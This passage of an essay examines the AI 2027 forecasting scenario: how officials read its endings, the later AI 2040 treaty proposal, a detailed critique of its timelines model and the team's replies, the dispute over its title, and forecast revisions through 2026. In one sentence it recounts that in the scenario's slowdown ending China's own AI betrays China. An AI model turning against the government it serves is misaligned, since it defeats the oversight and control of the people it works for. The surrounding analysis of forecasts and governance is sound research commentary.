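Gyges's main example was Vice President JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Gyges thought this showed that the scenario had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. Another reader replied that Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, so getting a vice president to even consider pausing was a major success. Vance's answer is consistent with both readings, because it doesn't show what he would have said before reading the scenario.

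The race ending makes an arms race look like a bad idea, since America refuses a pause because it is winning, and everyone dies. This counts against Gyges's reading, as does the authors' statement that slowing down is the better choice. But the slowdown ending supports it. America rejects a treaty, sets out to win, and ends up dominating a world government after China's own AI betrays China. An official could easily conclude that a short delay for safety is fine as long as America has far more computing power.

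Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 depicts an incompetent government under the influence of corporate lobbyists. That answers the charge that the authors admire what their fictional president does, but it doesn't help readers who took the president's choices as the realistic options, and in 2025 the team had no detailed alternative to show them.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project supplied that alternative in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, in place of the "endorsed" ending it had planned. Unlike AI 2027, *AI 2040* is a recommendation. In its story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander described *AI 2040* as a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

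The central proposal is a deal between the major powers that each can verify and that bans runaway intelligence explosions. The extra decade gives researchers time to solve alignment and governments time to prepare. According to Axios' *First look*, a news report based on early access to the plan, companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly, and Kokotajlo wanted them to share "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. The blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* adds that many companies and countries would be allowed to catch up with the leaders. No state should then be able to safely break the deal by suddenly using a large computing cluster to build superintelligence.

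Even this slowdown would be very fast by ordinary standards. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. They sum up the endings of AI 2027 as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. "Irreversible" is slightly too harsh, since the committee might give up its control, but their summary explains why readers wanted a third option.

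As a model to follow, AI 2040 answers most of that complaint. It replaces the small committee with many companies and countries, and China, the loser in the slowdown ending, becomes a partner in the deal. It also moves towards the position of Buterin, who wanted more time and a wider spread of capabilities.

Axios pointed to obstacles to following the plan: a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and a Trump administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo replied that it was still good to recommend the right course, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. One reader thought the team expected the treaty to break down eventually, which would make it essential for alignment research to get far enough ahead first. The same reader noted that the plan largely discounts the chance that a small laboratory could find a way to build superintelligence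 without enormous computing power, but mostly agreed with the team about that.

AI 2040 is also less useful to a government that waits too long, because a ban on intelligence explosions has to be in force before one starts. In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a treaty only in December 2027 and fail to agree on one. By then, AIs are already doing all the research in both countries.

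## The dispute over the dates and the title

The dates in AI 2027 have drawn more technical criticism than anything in its plot. They matter because how long governments have to agree on a treaty depends on when AGI arrives. Part of the dispute is about what the authors were predicting.

### What the authors forecast

At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal year for AGI, the single year they thought most likely. Their median years, by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Lifland told AXRP that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the launch, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that other members of the team had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five of the futures the team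 could imagine would be slower.

An invented example shows how the mode and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the year with the highest chance. The running total is 25% by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028 and 52% by the end of 2029, so the median is 2029. This forecaster could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there was a 75% chance that AGI would come later.

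One reader questioned whether the story's dates were even the most likely ones. Always picking the most likely next step, as the authors did, tends to produce a schedule that is too fast. If each of ten steps will most likely take two months but might take a year, adding up the most likely durations gives 20 months, but at least one long delay is quite likely. A member of the team maintained that the story was close to the dates most of the authors thought most likely, which were around 2027 or 2028.

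On 22 November 2025 the team added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027* saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. The clarification was useful but came more than seven months after the launch, when most of the audience had already seen the title.

### How the timelines model works

The first major milestone in the scenario is the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, one of the five research supplements, defines it as an AI that is cheap to run and can do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This coding includes implementing experiments but not choosing them.

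Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when it would arrive. The simpler method extended a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that time horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, and every 3.5 months in 2024–25, although the faster rate was based on few models.

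The model started in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which first doubled in 4.5 months. One version kept that doubling time constant, while the other made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. Lifland gave this second version a 45% chance of being right.

The team had several reasons for thinking that doublings might speed up. An AI that is better than people at everything should be able to finish tasks of any length, so its time horizon would eventually have to rise steeply. Longer tasks might also require few extra skills. The team guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each of those steps contains about six doublings, so the second would take roughly half as long as the first if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

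The choice between the two versions changes the forecast a lot. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought 10 years. Counting only working hours, reaching those horizons from 15 minutes takes about 10 and 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, the doublings would take about 45 and 73 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they would take about 29 and 37 months. In that case, Lifland's requirement adds only eight months, although his time horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's.

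The full model then added some months for the AI to become cheap and shortened the forecast time because AIs would increasingly speed up AI research. It ran many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. The team preferred its second method, which started by forecasting when AIs would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then estimated how long they would need to get from good test scores to real work.

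### The critique and the team's answer

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors. The critique covered only the timelines forecast, which titotal called "pretty bad", mainly because its structure had little evidence behind it.

The most memorable objection was that if each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.4 and the third 4.86. The first 10 take about 39 months in total, and the first 20 about 53. The whole infinite series adds up to 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so the time horizon is infinite after five years. With the model's first doubling of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months.

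For a starting horizon H₀ and a first doubling time T, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, the horizon after time t is H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T)^−6.58. The horizon becomes infinite when t reaches ten times T. Beyond that the formula produces nonsense, and titotal found that its answer for 2030 was a complex number. The date when the horizon becomes infinite also doesn't depend on H₀, which is odd for a forecast that is supposed to extrapolate from what AIs can do today. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the team's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

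As titotal accepted, the curve could be a good approximation for a few years even though it eventually reaches infinity, and the model stops using it once an AI passes the threshold for a superhuman coder. But titotal thought the team needed good evidence for this particular curve and had none. Many other curves also rise faster than an exponential and would give different dates.

The critique made several other points:

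- The original model treated both the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% reduction as exactly known. The reduction was one of the most influential numbers in the model.
- The team used the recent doubling time, although METR had warned that the recent speed-up might be a one-off gain.
- A year-long job might be much harder for an AI than a week-long one. It takes real experience, and AIs have far fewer examples of such work to learn from.
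- One argument for faster doublings pointed the wrong way. The team had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But shorter delays make public progress look faster than progress inside the companies.
- The team had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but then used its own judgement for the date when AIs would reach the top.
- A graph the team had promoted on social media didn't match what the model usually produced.

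Lifland replied on behalf of Kokotajlo and himself. He apologised for the graph, dropped the argument about release delays and agreed that the RE-Bench forecasts fitted poorly with the time-horizon trend. He admitted the write-up should have explained some choices more clearly. The team awarded titotal $500 under its scheme for rewarding critics.

He defended the rest. He thought forecasters had to estimate important factors even without data, and that it was reasonable to adjust a fitted curve with judgement. For instance, titotal preferred a RE-Bench curve that levelled off at a score of 0.5, when existing solutions already scored 1. On the shrinking doublings, he argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would surely be easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, but he conceded that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary.

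Lifland's main conclusion was that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. A revised version of the model, already online, had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He added that even someone who ruled out shrinking doubling times would get a chance above 10% from the rest of the model. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change the team's overall median, then edited the reply to say it plausibly would.

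He also called the model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. This didn't satisfy one commenter, who thought the authors had tuned the model to match their intuitions and might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. But he pointed out that the supplement prominently displayed a much later median of 2032 from the outside forecasters at FutureSearch.

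The critique weakens the supplement more than the story's dates, which the team had mostly settled before it finished the forecast. The calculation therefore gave the dates less support than readers may have assumed. Lifland admitted that the supplement didn't prominently warn readers how much it relied on judgement. He had hesitated to add a warning in case people dismissed the forecast entirely, though he suspected he might be rationalising.

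Acting on an estimate this rough can still be sensible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argued that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen, so nobody can be sure of the date. He therefore thought a plan was equally bad whether it needed superintelligence to come after 2027 or needed it to come in 2027 and had no fallback. This supports preparing for an early date, but it doesn't justify presenting the date as better established than it is.

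### The quarrel over the title

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disliked the title because it gave a year. He wrote on LessWrong that it meant "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term attention, at the expense of more cooperative people. He didn't complain at the time because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect.

Kokotajlo was surprised and replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected. The team had chosen the title after surveying its members. In the survey, Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", a reference to his 2021 post, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions had already persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better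 than "AI 2027". Yudkowsky then said his silence may have been a mistake.

The third choice might not have avoided the problem, since a colleague pointed out that its proposed web address was superintelligence2027.com. Another reader objected that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence would look like and is mostly about how and when powerful AI arrives.

Oliver Habryka, who designed the website, argued that people who expect AGI that soon should say so loudly, so that others take the prediction seriously and it can be proved wrong. Another team member replied that the authors had never been sure of the date, and that the website made clear that the story was one plausible course of events, perhaps close to the most likely.

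That is true of the text, but far more people see the title than read the text. Most of the authors estimated that AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027, so they chose a title that they expected would probably look wrong. One reader thought this would hardly matter, because nobody would mind the title if AI was clearly transforming the world by then, and "AI 2029" would have looked just as bad if it wasn't.

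Vollmer was in charge of communications, but he doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the title or defended the dates. A commenter identified him and other team members in a question-and-answer session at Astral Codex Ten. The funding proposal he posted gave the team's view that AGI might come within a few years. His LessWrong comments about AI are largely about investing, and his name isn't on any of the forecast updates in the AI Futures Project's list of posts from December 2025 to October 2026. No forecast of his own seems to have played a part in the dispute.

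### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project replaced the disputed model on 31 December 2025 with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers when AI will automate coding and how quickly progress will speed up afterwards. The team didn't want to simply trust the experts, because experts disagree so much. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116 for AGI, depending on the definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about 2027 and 2028.

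The new model's first milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The milestone isn't identical to the superhuman coder, but both dates were well after early 2027, when AI automates coding in the story.

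The dates soon moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. The project said that METR had revised its measurements and that new models had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

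By August the team preferred a different method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would, and that disagreements about how sharply the trend would curve upwards could lead to vastly different dates. They were conceding much of what titotal had argued 14 months earlier. The new method extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, by estimating how often the gain above 1 doubles. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after another. The resulting dates were only slightly earlier.

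The biggest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

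That update reports that all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Such an AI is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The scenario's Agent-4, which appears in September 2027, is about that capable. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

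Simple extrapolations in the same post gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend on one curve. But several of them used figures from AI companies, and the METR report influenced the authors more than any other evidence. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI's share were still 80%, AI would be multiplying the rate of progress by only about 1.2. The authors published quickly and said there might be errors, but doubted any would overturn the main conclusions. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

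### The story's pace against events

In February 2026, the team's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by category, gives a mean of 75%. If progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which spans 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, more data had raised the team's preliminary estimate of the pace to about 75%.

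A critic at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected test scores and data-centre construction. The team itself estimated that uplift was only 17% of what it had predicted, which is a serious gap because the plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. The team answered that AI companies' revenue, which was 80% of the predicted level at the time of the grading, had since passed that level. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but not that AI is accelerating research. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a better answer, because the 1.7-fold speed-up the team calculated from it is ahead of the story.
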